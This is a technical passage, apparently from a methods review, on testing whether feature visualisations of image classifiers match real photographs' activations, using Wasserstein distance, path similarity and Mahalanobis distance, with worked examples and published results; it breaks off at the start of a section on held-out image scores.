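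The test should flag channel statistics that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, maximum and standard deviation of most channels are higher for familiar images than for out-of-distribution ones. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) similarly finds that out-of-distribution images activate the core features of their predicted class more weakly than real members of that class do. Activation maximisation, however, tends to raise activations. A detector that treats only weak responses as suspicious could therefore rate a visualisation with ten times the normal activation as exceptionally familiar.

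### Comparing sorted values

Two images can have the same mean and variance in a channel even when their activations are quite different. Suppose a channel for eyes has four positions. A photograph with one clear eye gives activations of 2, 2, 6 and 2, and a visualisation covered in fainter eyes gives 4, 0, 4 and 4. Both have a mean of 3. The deviations from the mean are −1, −1, 3 and −1 for the photograph and 1, −3, 1 and 1 for the visualisation. Their squares add up to 12 in both cases, so both sample variances are 12/3 = 4.

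Sorting the values from lowest to highest reveals the difference:

| | Photograph | Visualisation | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The average of the absolute differences is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which is 2 here. In general, for two sets of n values,

W = (1/n) × (|x₍₁₎ − y₍₁₎| + … + |x₍ₙ₎ − y₍ₙ₎|)

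where x₍₁₎ is the lowest value in one set, y₍₁₎ is the lowest in the other, and so on. We can think of W as the average distance that the values in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. It is zero only if the two sorted lists are identical. If the two maps have different numbers of positions, the program can compare percentiles instead of individual values.

The shape of a distribution can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that features of familiar images in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 resemble the positive half of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Features of unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images resemble the positive half of a Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and a heavier tail. The difference depended on the architecture, since both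 distributions looked Gaussian in a ViT-B-16 vision transformer. These distributions describe a layer's features over many images, not one channel's values over positions, but they show why matching only the mean and variance may not be enough.

Görgün and colleagues found that no standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, consistently fitted the activations within a network, so VITAL compares sorted activation values directly. It sorts the values for each reference image and averages the sorted lists to get a typical profile, which can also serve as the reference in a test. VITAL's own images should score well on such a test because VITAL minimises the squared differences from this profile.

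Pooling the values from all reference images into one list is riskier. Suppose half the photographs give 2 at all four positions and the other half give 6. The pooled list is then half 2s and half 6s. Every photograph is at a distance of 2 from it, while a visualisation with 2, 2, 6 and 6 matches it perfectly but resembles none of the photographs. Averaging the profiles has a similar problem, because it gives 4 at every position, which matches no photograph. Measuring the distance to each reference image separately and taking the smallest, or the average of the smallest few, avoids both problems.

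Each distance is in its channel's own units, so channels with large activations would dominate a simple average across the layer. Dividing each distance by the channel's standard deviation over the reference images prevents this.

### How channel statistics mislead

The most serious weakness is that every channel can look normal even when the combination is impossible. In the toy layer, the visualisation at (8, 2) has standardised differences of 1.3 for fur and −1.3 for eyes, while photograph 5, at (8, 8), has 1.3 for both, so their absolute scores are identical. Comparing sorted values within each channel doesn't help, because it also treats the channels separately. Detecting the odd combination requires a measure that accounts for how channels vary together, such as Mahalanobis distance.

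Like averaging, sorting discards positions, so rearranging the values within a channel doesn't change the distance. A face with its eyes below its mouth could have almost the same sorted values in every channel as a normal face. Sorting also discards where features are relative to each other, so each channel's sorted list can still match if fur and eyes are active at the same positions in photographs but at different positions in the visualisation.

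Repeated patterns cause the opposite problem, because they can produce a large difference even when the pattern itself is familiar. Görgün and colleagues observe that repetition appears as many high activations in a channel. If a visualisation shows twenty realistic eyes, the eye channel will have a high mean, few zeros and a large Wasserstein distance from photographs that show two. If the channel's maximum is normal but its share of high values is not, repetition is the likely cause. If the maximum is also far above the range for real images, the pattern is probably exaggerated too. Another check is to repeat the measurement on crops that contain only one or two copies of the pattern. For a honeycomb or a brick wall, the reference photographs will be repetitive as well.

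The activations from a single image also provide much less information than the same number of independent values would. For a standard 224-pixel input, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 = 49 positions per channel, and neighbouring positions respond to large, overlapping areas of the image. If the 49 values were independent, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.14 standard deviations (1/√49). If they carry only as much information as five independent values, it is about 0.45 (1/√5), about three times as large. A standard significance test that treats all 49 as separate observations will therefore produce too many false positives. Early layers have thousands of positions per channel, but the values at those positions still come from only one image.

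It is safer to treat each image as one observation. The researcher computes one score per image, such as the average Wasserstein distance over channels, and ranks the visualisation's score among the scores of held-out photographs.

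## Comparing activations layer by layer

A visualisation can produce typical activations at one layer of a network and unusual ones at another. Path similarity measures how alike two inputs' activations are at each layer. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it to test whether a network processes feature visualisations the same way it processes photographs.

### How to compute path similarity

Geirhos and colleagues think of the path to a unit as the collection of earlier units that take part in activating it. If each unit either took part (1) or didn't (0), a program could compare two paths by correlating their lists of 0s and 1s at each layer. The correlation would be 1 if both paths used the same units, 0 if they overlapped only as much as expected by chance, and −1 if each path used exactly the units the other didn't. Real activations vary in strength, so the program correlates the activations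 themselves.

The study mainly uses Spearman's rank correlation. The program replaces each activation in a layer with its rank, from lowest to highest, and correlates the ranks. If no two activations are equal, the result is

ρ = 1 − 6 (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of activations and d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences between the two inputs' ranks for each unit. After a ReLU, many activations are exactly zero. Tied values share their average rank, and the program then has to correlate the ranks directly instead of using the shortcut.

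Three common alternatives are Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and L1 distance. Pearson correlation uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks, so it measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Cosine similarity multiplies the two inputs' activations unit by unit, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors, which is like Pearson correlation without first subtracting the means. L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the activations, so a lower value means the activations are more alike.

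Suppose that a photograph gives activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6 in a layer with four units. The measures disagree about which other inputs resemble it:

| Other input | Difference from the photograph | Spearman | Pearson | Cosine | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 60 | Every unit ten times as strong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 108 |
| 11, 12, 13, 16 | 10 added to every unit | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 40 |
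| 1, 2, 3, 60 | One unit ten times as strong | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 54 |
| 2, 1, 3, 6 | Two weakest units swapped | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 2 |

Spearman correlation compares only the ranks of activations, so it can give a perfect score to an input with one wildly exaggerated activation, yet it penalises a trivial swap between two weak ones. This is a limitation for feature visualisations, which often activate their target units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues chose ranks because they wanted to know whether the same units respond, not whether the responses are linearly related. L1 distance keeps the magnitudes, but it grows with the number and size of a layer's activations, so distances at different layers aren't comparable. It makes sense to report a correlation and a distance together.

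Geirhos and colleagues correlated the activations of whole layers without averaging over positions. Two photographs of cats can then have a low correlation because the cats are in different parts of the image, which brings the same-class baseline closer to the different-class one.

### The test on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues tested visualisations of class outputs in Inception-V1, because each output has a known intended meaning. They picked 10 ImageNet classes at random and made 10 visualisations for each using the method of Olah and colleagues. At each of 138 layers and sub-layers, they calculated the average similarity between photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between photographs and visualisations of the same class.

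The researchers estimated that comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes this way would take about 1,800 years, because a single Spearman correlation in the largest layer took a third of a second. Even with 10 classes, they computed only every tenth same-class comparison, every hundredth different-class comparison and every fifth comparison between a photograph and a visualisation.

At each layer, they normalised the visualisations' average similarity so that the same-class baseline became 1 and the different-class baseline 0. The visualisations scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for a cat visualisation as to those for photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion, so the use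 of ranks can't explain the result. Nor can the skipped comparisons, because cosine similarity was fast enough to compute for every pair.

A score of 0 means that the visualisations lacked the extra similarity that comes from belonging to the same class. Their activations could still be correlated, because unrelated photographs also have a good deal in common. The rise near the end of the network is less reassuring than it looks, because any optimisation that raises the cat logit has to push the second-to-last layer's activations in a cat-like direction. Geirhos and colleagues caution that a high correlation in late layers doesn't show that the activations arose along the same path.

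Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the visualisations scored badly only because they were unfamiliar inputs. They recalculated the baselines on photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set with the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains only objects from outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They conclude that an ordinary change of dataset can't explain the result, though a much larger shift than the one from ImageNet to NINCO still could.

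This control is informative but indirect, because it compares the new photographs with each other, whereas the original score compares visualisations with ImageNet photographs. A closer parallel would compare ImageNet-V2 photographs of cats with ImageNet photographs of cats.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for trusting a visualisation, so a method that passes may still be unreliable. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but not to the cow. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass could pass, because its activations would match those of the training photographs, yet it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues also note that other networks might give different results.

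### Prototypes that outscored photographs

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) respond to an early version of the study and argue that visualisations can follow natural paths if they are generated differently. Their images, which they call prototypes, strongly activate a class output while keeping the network's internal activations close to those for real images.

Tagade and Rumbelow's method changes the pixels directly instead of working in Fourier space. It starts from an image to which the network assigns about equal probability for every class, then raises the class logit while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. At each step it randomly rescales, rotates and shifts the image. They chose the size of these changes using path similarity, which is also the measure in the later test, so the choice favours a high score.

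They tested prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes in ResNet-18 and Inception-V1. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs at every layer and used Spearman correlation to compare this class mean with the prototype, with the individual photographs and with 100 photographs from other classes. Averaged over all layers, the similarities were:

| Compared with the class mean | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
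|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

For ResNet-18, the normalised score is (0.54 − 0.41)/(0.50 − 0.41), or about 1.4. For Inception-V1, it is (0.56 − 0.40)/(0.50 − 0.40), or 1.6. Both are well above the score of 1 for an average photograph of the class.

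But the baselines are only 0.09 and 0.10 apart, less than twice the reported spread of the individual scores. Rounding the averages to two decimal places alone means the ResNet-18 score could be anywhere between about 1.3 and 1.6. If the spread describes variation between classes, it would be more useful to compare similarities within each class, since some classes may have higher similarities overall. If prototypes scored higher than photographs of the same class in 10 of 11 classes, that would be much stronger evidence than a difference of 0.04 between two averages.

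The gap between the baselines also varies by layer. Tagade and Rumbelow report that the raw similarities stay close through most of the network and separate sharply only at the end. Their normalised scores above 1 in the early layers may therefore reflect only tiny differences in raw similarity.

Tagade and Rumbelow also measured L1 distance to the class mean. Prototypes were closer to it than photographs of the same class were on average in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of Inception-V1's 223. The corresponding counts for Spearman similarity were 38 of 67 and 147 of 224. They conclude that in most layers a prototype is closer to the mean than any individual photograph, but a comparison with the average doesn't rule out that some photographs were closer.

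### Why an average-like image can beat every photograph

Geirhos and colleagues compared one image with another, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared an image with a class mean. A simple model shows how this difference affects the scores.

Suppose that each photograph's activations at some layer combine a pattern c, shared by the whole class, with a pattern e that is unique to the photograph. The two patterns are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the shared pattern accounts for a quarter of the variance in a photograph's activations, then

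a = 0.5c + 0.87e

because 0.5² is 0.25 and 0.87² is about 0.75. Two photographs have only c in common, so they correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the mean of many photographs, the unique patterns cancel out and leave almost pure c. Each photograph correlates with c at 0.5, so it also correlates with the mean at about 0.5. With a mean of 100 photographs, the figure is 0.51 for a photograph included in the mean and 0.49 for a new one.

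An input that produced the pattern c and nothing else would correlate with the mean at about 0.99. It would outscore every real photograph by a wide margin, even though no real photograph produces such activations. Real photographs score lower because each has its own details, such as pose or background.

The same-class similarity of 0.50 that Tagade and Rumbelow report is therefore compatible with photographs that correlate with each other at only 0.25. Raw scores from the two kinds of comparison are not directly comparable.

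However, using a class mean doesn't by itself explain why the two studies reached opposite results. With Pearson correlation and standardised activations, an input's correlation with the mean is its average correlation with the individual photographs times a constant, about 2 in this example. The constant is the same for the visualisation and both baselines, so it cancels out of the normalised score. With Spearman correlation and a mean of raw activations, this is only approximately true.

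An image close to the average has an advantage in either comparison. In the model, c correlates with each photograph at 0.5, twice as strongly as the photographs correlate with each other. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports this pattern in practice. Its method starts from a real photograph and raises a chosen activation, while a penalty keeps the activations at an intermediate layer close to their original values. The paper measured Pearson correlation between pairs of images, without using a class mean. Standard feature visualisations again scored poorly, but the altered photographs were more similar to real photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other.

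This required a penalty of moderate strength. When the penalty was too strong, similarity was excellent in early layers but got worse in later ones. With no penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary feature visualisations. Based on the model, raising the class activation may strengthen what the class has in common and weaken the details that distinguish one photograph from another. This is a more modest reading of the high-scoring images than that of *Feature Accentuation*, which calls them "supernatural".

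An input can score high without any features of the class. The model can reproduce the Inception-V1 baselines of 0.50 and 0.40 if we divide the shared pattern into a part common to all photographs, with 20% of the variance, and a part specific to the class, with 5%. If the common part accounts for 40% of an input's variance and the class-specific part is missing, the input's correlation with the class mean would be about 0.57, slightly above the prototypes' 0.56.

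The prototypes may still have class features, but the average similarity can't rule out that they lack them. One remedy is to average the activations over photographs from many classes and subtract this mean from every input's activations before comparing. In the model, this removes the advantage of a generic input, because the class mean then contains only the class-specific part.

L1 distance has a related weakness. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for one photograph in ten and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1. Nine in ten photographs are at a distance of 1 from the mean and the tenth is at 9, so the average distance is 1.8. A blank image that doesn't activate the unit is at a distance of only 1. In a layer full of such units, an input that activates almost nothing would be closer to the mean than a typical photograph.

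What remains of the reply is still substantial. Tagade and Rumbelow show three ResNet-18 examples made with their own method and with the standard one, and give the average Spearman similarity of each:

| Class | Prototype | Standard visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three standard visualisations score below 0.41, the average for photographs of other classes, which agrees with Geirhos and colleagues' findings. All three prototypes score far above it, so images made by optimisation don't have to score as poorly as they did on Inception-V1. The low L1 distances also make it unlikely that the prototypes greatly exaggerate activations throughout the network, which Spearman correlation alone could not have shown. But a normalised score of 1.6 is no better than a score of 1 for judging resemblance to real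 photographs.

Tagade and Rumbelow also used the prototypes to predict mistakes, which tests their usefulness more directly. The prototype for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns less reliably on darker-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs for each group, and the network's accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. With groups of that size, the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the result is only suggestive. They also predicted that the network would confuse mortarboards with academic gowns when a face was visible. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one.

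Direct replications of the original comparison are hard to find. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated it on a range of newer networks, so it is unclear whether the result holds for vision transformers, for example. VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, would be especially interesting to test because it matches sorted activations, so its images could still score poorly in a position-by-position comparison.

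### Requiring one real image to match at every layer

Averages can also hide the fact that a visualisation resembles different photographs at different layers. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, give a stricter criterion, which they developed for the simulated images used to test self-driving cars. A generated image x passes if there is at least one real image r of the same scenario for which

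distance(a_l(x), a_l(r)) ≤ ε at every selected layer l

Here a_l(x) stands for the activations of x at layer l, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Importantly, r must be the same image at every layer.

For a feature visualisation, r can be any photograph in the reference set. Since distances grow with the size of a layer, it helps to set a separate limit for each layer and divide by it, so that 1 or less counts as close. Suppose that a visualisation has these (invented) distances from three photographs:

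| Photograph | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

At each layer, one of the photographs is close to the visualisation, so the visualisation would pass at every layer if a researcher looked for the nearest photograph at each one separately. But no single photograph is close at all three layers, so the visualisation fails the stricter criterion. Its score is 1.7, the smallest value in the last column.

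Cheng and colleagues point out that a limited collection of real images makes such a test conservative. Adding photographs can only reduce the distance to the best match or leave it unchanged. The test may therefore fail because the reference set lacks a suitable photograph, but adding photographs could not turn a pass into a failure.

The limits need to come from real images. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) suggest setting the thresholds for their related tests at the 95th percentile of the distances between matched real pairs. A feature visualisation has no matching photograph, so it is more practical to score both the visualisation and each held-out photograph by their best match in the reference set, then rank the visualisation's score among the photographs' scores.

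The stricter criterion doesn't exclude images whose activations are close to the class average. In the simple model, an input with exactly the class's mean activations is about 30% closer to each photograph than the photographs are to each other, so it would easily pass unless the ranking also flags unusually low scores.

The choice of layers also matters, because a match at the end of a network can be misleading. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) studies encoders, networks that convert an image into a vector representing its content. It reports that a few small edits to a white canvas were enough for an encoder to give the image a high similarity score with a target, although the image looked nothing like the target to a person. Gradually blending such an image into a real photograph of the target often made the similarity drop sharply before recovering. The paper concludes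 that the encoder can produce a high similarity score in two distinct ways, only one of which involves natural images.

The same blending test could be useful for feature visualisations. It would need a baseline, because a blend of two ordinary photographs looks like a double exposure and might also reduce the similarity.

### Similar activations and similar reasons

Path similarity normally counts every unit in a layer, including those that have no influence on the output. Safaei and colleagues give the example of a driving system that turns left for both a real image and its simulated counterpart, but reacts to a pedestrian in one and a road sign in the other. They argue that comparing all the activations could miss this difference. They instead search for the smallest part of each image that would have to change to alter the system's decision, and then compare those parts.

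A layer-by-layer comparison could apply this idea by weighting each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. Görgün and colleagues use such weights when they generate images for inner units. In one example, the target unit detects an animal's ear. An earlier channel responds strongly to the background, but layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the target's activation backwards through the network, assigns that response little relevance. Weighting by relevance would stop a shared background from raising the similarity score, but the score would then depend on how accurate the relevance estimates are.

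*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which evaluates attribution methods, compares activations throughout ResNet50 using cosine similarity and mean squared error. It treats these measurements as evidence that the activations are geometrically similar. It uses a separate intervention, which gives more direct evidence, to test whether the output depends on the same features.

For a visualisation of "cat", a researcher could find the units that respond most strongly to photographs of cats, set their activations to zero and run the network again. If this greatly reduces the cat logit for photographs but barely changes it for the visualisation, the visualisation activates the output through different units, even if its path similarity is high. Setting the same number of randomly chosen units to zero would show how much of the reduction would occur whichever units were removed.

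## Computing and calibrating a Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance can detect an unusual combination of channel values even when each value is normal on its own. The squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the visualisation's activation vector, μ is the mean vector of the reference set and Σ is the reference set's covariance matrix. The difference x − μ lists how far the visualisation is from the mean in each channel. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is the equivalent of dividing by a variance when there are many channels. The ᵀ turns the first copy of the difference from a column into a row, so that the product is a single number. Its square root, d, is the Mahalanobis distance.

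If the channels were uncorrelated, d² would be the sum of the squared standardised differences, z₁² + z₂² + … . For two channels with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, the squared distance of a point (a, b) is

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. For (2, 2), d² is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, so d is about 2.1. For (2, −2), d² is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, so d is about 8.9. The two Mahalanobis distances differ for the same reason as in the toy layer, where the visualisation's 4.2 standard deviations were also a Mahalanobis distance.

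No published study seems to have applied the Mahalanobis distance to feature visualisations of image classifiers, although one has applied it to optimised time series. Most of the evidence below comes from research on detecting out-of-distribution photographs or text. The formula and the statistics of estimation also apply to visualisations, but the detection rates may not.

### The procedure

1. Choose the layer, the reference set, the held-out real images and the other baselines before looking at any scores.
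2. Run all the images through the network with the same preprocessing and record the layer's activations. If the layer contains the target channel, leave that channel out.
3. Average each channel over its positions to get one vector per image.
4. Calculate μ and Σ from the reference images only.
5. Regularise Σ, which means adjusting it so that its inverse exists and is stable, then invert it.
6. Score the held-out real images and the other baselines.
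7. Score the visualisations with the same μ and Σ.
8. Report each visualisation's rank among the held-out images and its normalised score.

The report should specify whether its scores are d or d². Squaring doesn't affect the rank, but it changes the normalised score. If the average d² is 600 for held-out images of the same class, 800 for other classes and 1,200 for the visualisation, the normalised score is 3. With the square roots of these figures, it is about 2.7.

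Software may use another scale. In *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, from the out-of-distribution detection library pytorch-ood, the code adds up the products of the deviations without dividing by the number of images, then halves the final result. With 50,000 reference images, its score is d² divided by 100,000. The score still ranks inputs correctly, but it can't be compared with a theoretical value of d² or with a score from a fit to a different number of images.

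A Mahalanobis distance can also be computed at each position, without averaging activations over positions. Bertoldo and Arrustico (2023), in *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images*, treated the activations at each position as a separate vector, fitted one mean and covariance matrix to all of them, and drew a heatmap of the distances. Such a heatmap could show which part of a visualisation is unusual. But some components of their distance were high along the borders and corners of normal images, probably because convolutional layers pad the edges of their input. The fair comparison for a visualisation's corner is therefore the same corner in held-out photographs.

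### One covariance matrix or several

The simplest choice is one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole training set, which suits the question of whether a visualisation resembles any training image. However, this covariance includes the differences between classes. Suppose a channel averages 0 for cats and 10 for cars, with a variance of 1 within each class and equal numbers of both. Over all images, the mean is 5 and the variance is 26. A visualisation at 5 gets a distance of 0, although it is 5 standard deviations from each class's mean.

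A separate mean and covariance matrix for each class avoids this problem but needs far more images per class. A compromise is to give each class its own mean and estimate one shared covariance matrix from every image's deviation from its own class mean:

Σ = (1/N) × sum over all images of (x − μ_c)(x − μ_c)ᵀ

Here N is the total number of images and μ_c is the mean of the image's class. ImageNet's training set has about 1,300 images per class but nearly 1.3 million in total, so the shared matrix is much easier to estimate. However, sharing the matrix assumes that all classes vary in the same way.

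Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the shared version to detect unfamiliar images. If each class's activations follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix, the formula for the class probabilities has the same form as softmax. This suggested to them, but did not prove, that a softmax classifier's activations might be distributed this way. They found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, measured by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the network's own classification.

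They trained ResNet and DenseNet classifiers on three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of objects, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They then tested whether the distance to the nearest class mean could separate images like those in the training set from images in other datasets. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, these are the shares of SVHN images that each method detected while correctly accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images:

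| Method | SVHN images detected |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% |
| ODIN, an improved softmax method | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance with input pre-processing | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance combined over layers | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance with both additions | 96.4% |

The full method outperformed ODIN on every pair of datasets, but the distance alone did much worse than ODIN in this example. The improvement came from two additions, input pre-processing and combining layers, and neither suits feature visualisations. Input pre-processing slightly alters the image being tested to bring it closer to the nearest class mean. Combining layers requires weights, which Lee and colleagues usually learned from examples of the unfamiliar dataset. When they instead tuned the method on adversarial images (images altered to fool the network),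 it detected 41.9% of SVHN images with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, down from 91.9%.

The score also uses the distance to the nearest class, whichever that is. For a visualisation of a class output, the distance to the intended class and the name of the nearest class are both worth reporting.

Later results for the method have been mixed. In one comparison in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), its average AUROC was 55.5%, against 95.0% for LINe, a competing method. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein found that performance varied widely across networks but improved when they scaled every activation vector to the same length.

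Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, compared the shared and per-class matrices with two simpler measures. One was ordinary (Euclidean) distance to the class mean. The other was standardised distance, which divides each channel's difference by its standard deviation but ignores correlations. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

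| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Euclidean | Standardised | Shared Σ | Σ per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 |

They conclude that no version is best in every case. Neither kind of full covariance matrix gave the best result in any of these four comparisons, although both detected random noise perfectly.

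Correlations were much more useful for detecting manufacturing defects. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) fitted Gaussian distributions to an ImageNet classifier's activations for photographs of flawless products. At the best layer of EfficientNet-B4, the average AUROC was 96.7% for Mahalanobis distance, 85.1% for standardised distance and 82.9% for Euclidean distance. They modelled only one kind of object at a time and regularised the covariance matrix, which may explain their better results.

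Using one matrix rather than several can also matter less than the example of cats and cars suggests. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a single mean and covariance matrix for all classes detected unfamiliar inputs almost as well as separate class means. *TrustMix* (2026) also uses one mean and covariance matrix, estimated from 1% of ImageNet's training images, and averages the distances over several blocks of the network. But these results concern natural inputs from other datasets. Optimisation can produce mixtures of classes that such datasets seldom contain, so separate class means are the safer choice for visualisations of class outputs.

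Euclidean and standardised distances are worth reporting too. If only the Mahalanobis distance is far above the range for held-out images, the visualisation probably combines ordinary channel values in an unusual way.

An inner unit may have only 50 top-activating patches, far too few to estimate its own covariance matrix. A researcher could instead find the top patches for many units in the same layer, subtract each unit's mean from its patches and estimate one covariance matrix from all the deviations. This extrapolates from work that shares a covariance matrix across classes, so it would need checking on held-out patches.

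### When there are too few images

A covariance matrix estimated from n images can show variation in at most n − 1 directions. Two images, for example, define a line, and the estimated variance at right angles to it is zero. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and ResNet50's second-to-last layer has 2,048 channels, so the estimate for one class has zero variance in at least 1,999 directions. The matrix is therefore singular, which means it has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by zero.

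A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with zero variance. This makes it a poor choice for testing visualisations, because an image that differs from the mean only in those directions has a distance of 0.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how a poor covariance estimate affects the detection of unfamiliar kinds of request. They trained a text classifier on five sentences per class and used the Mahalanobis distance for detection. When they estimated the 768-dimensional covariance matrix from the 60 training sentences, the AUROC was 85.0%. When they estimated it from about 30,000 sentences and kept the amount of training the same, the AUROC was 98.9%. The classifier's activations already separated familiar from unfamiliar requests, so the main problem was the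 covariance estimate. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 sentences, even though the matrix was still singular.

When more data are unavailable, the usual solution is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simple diagonal one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance of the channels, I is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere), and α is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage moves the variance along each principal component towards the average, so none remains zero.

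In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the variances along the two principal components are 1.9 and 0.1. With α = 0.1, they become 1.81 and 0.19. The squared distance of (2, 2) rises only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.4, but that of (2, −2) falls from 80 to 42. Shrinkage therefore makes the test less sensitive to unusual combinations, which is worthwhile only if the small variance was mostly an estimation error rather than a real property of the data.

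The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the shrunken matrix. This doesn't necessarily give the best detector, but in Talur and colleagues' experiments it performed almost the same as a fixed α of 0.1. They also tried keeping only the diagonal of Σ, which is the same as using standardised distance. With five sentences per class, the AUROCs in per cent were:

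| Dataset | Sentences used for Σ | No regularisation | Diagonal only | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |

When the number of CLINC150 sentences doubled to 1,500, the unregularised estimate worked as well as shrinkage. With 15 to 60 sentences, discarding every correlation worked about as well as shrinkage, so correlations estimated from so few sentences seem to have helped little.

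Shrinking towards v I treats all channels as if they had a similar variance. If one channel's activations are around 100 and another's around 0.1, v will be far too large for the second channel, and the test could miss even a big change in it. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation before shrinking solves this.

Channels that are zero for every reference image have a standard deviation of zero, so they can't be standardised. Rippel and colleagues found that standardised distance often failed on a ResNet for this reason. Adding a tiny constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix makes it invertible but can produce absurdly large scores. The pytorch-ood code adds 0.000001, so an activation of 1 in a channel that is zero for all the reference images adds half a million to the score. It is better to remove these channels and report separately whether the visualisation activates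 them.

Reducing the number of dimensions also makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate, and for large layers it is necessary. Without averaging over positions, the matrix for Inception-V1's largest layer would have about 645 billion entries. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) also reduces the dimensionality of its features before fitting. With 10,000 dimensions, estimating the matrix took at most a few minutes on a desktop processor, but the time rose abruptly beyond that.

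If averaging over positions does not reduce the number of dimensions enough, a researcher can choose a random subset of channels, repeat the test with several subsets and report all the results. Keeping only the largest principal components is more common but may remove the directions in which a visualisation is unusual. Whatever the method, the choice of dimensions should depend only on the reference images.

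### Why held-out images score higher

Even when the covariance matrix has an inverse, images used to estimate it get lower distances than new images from the same source. The size of this bias is easiest to see when the activations are exactly Gaussian.

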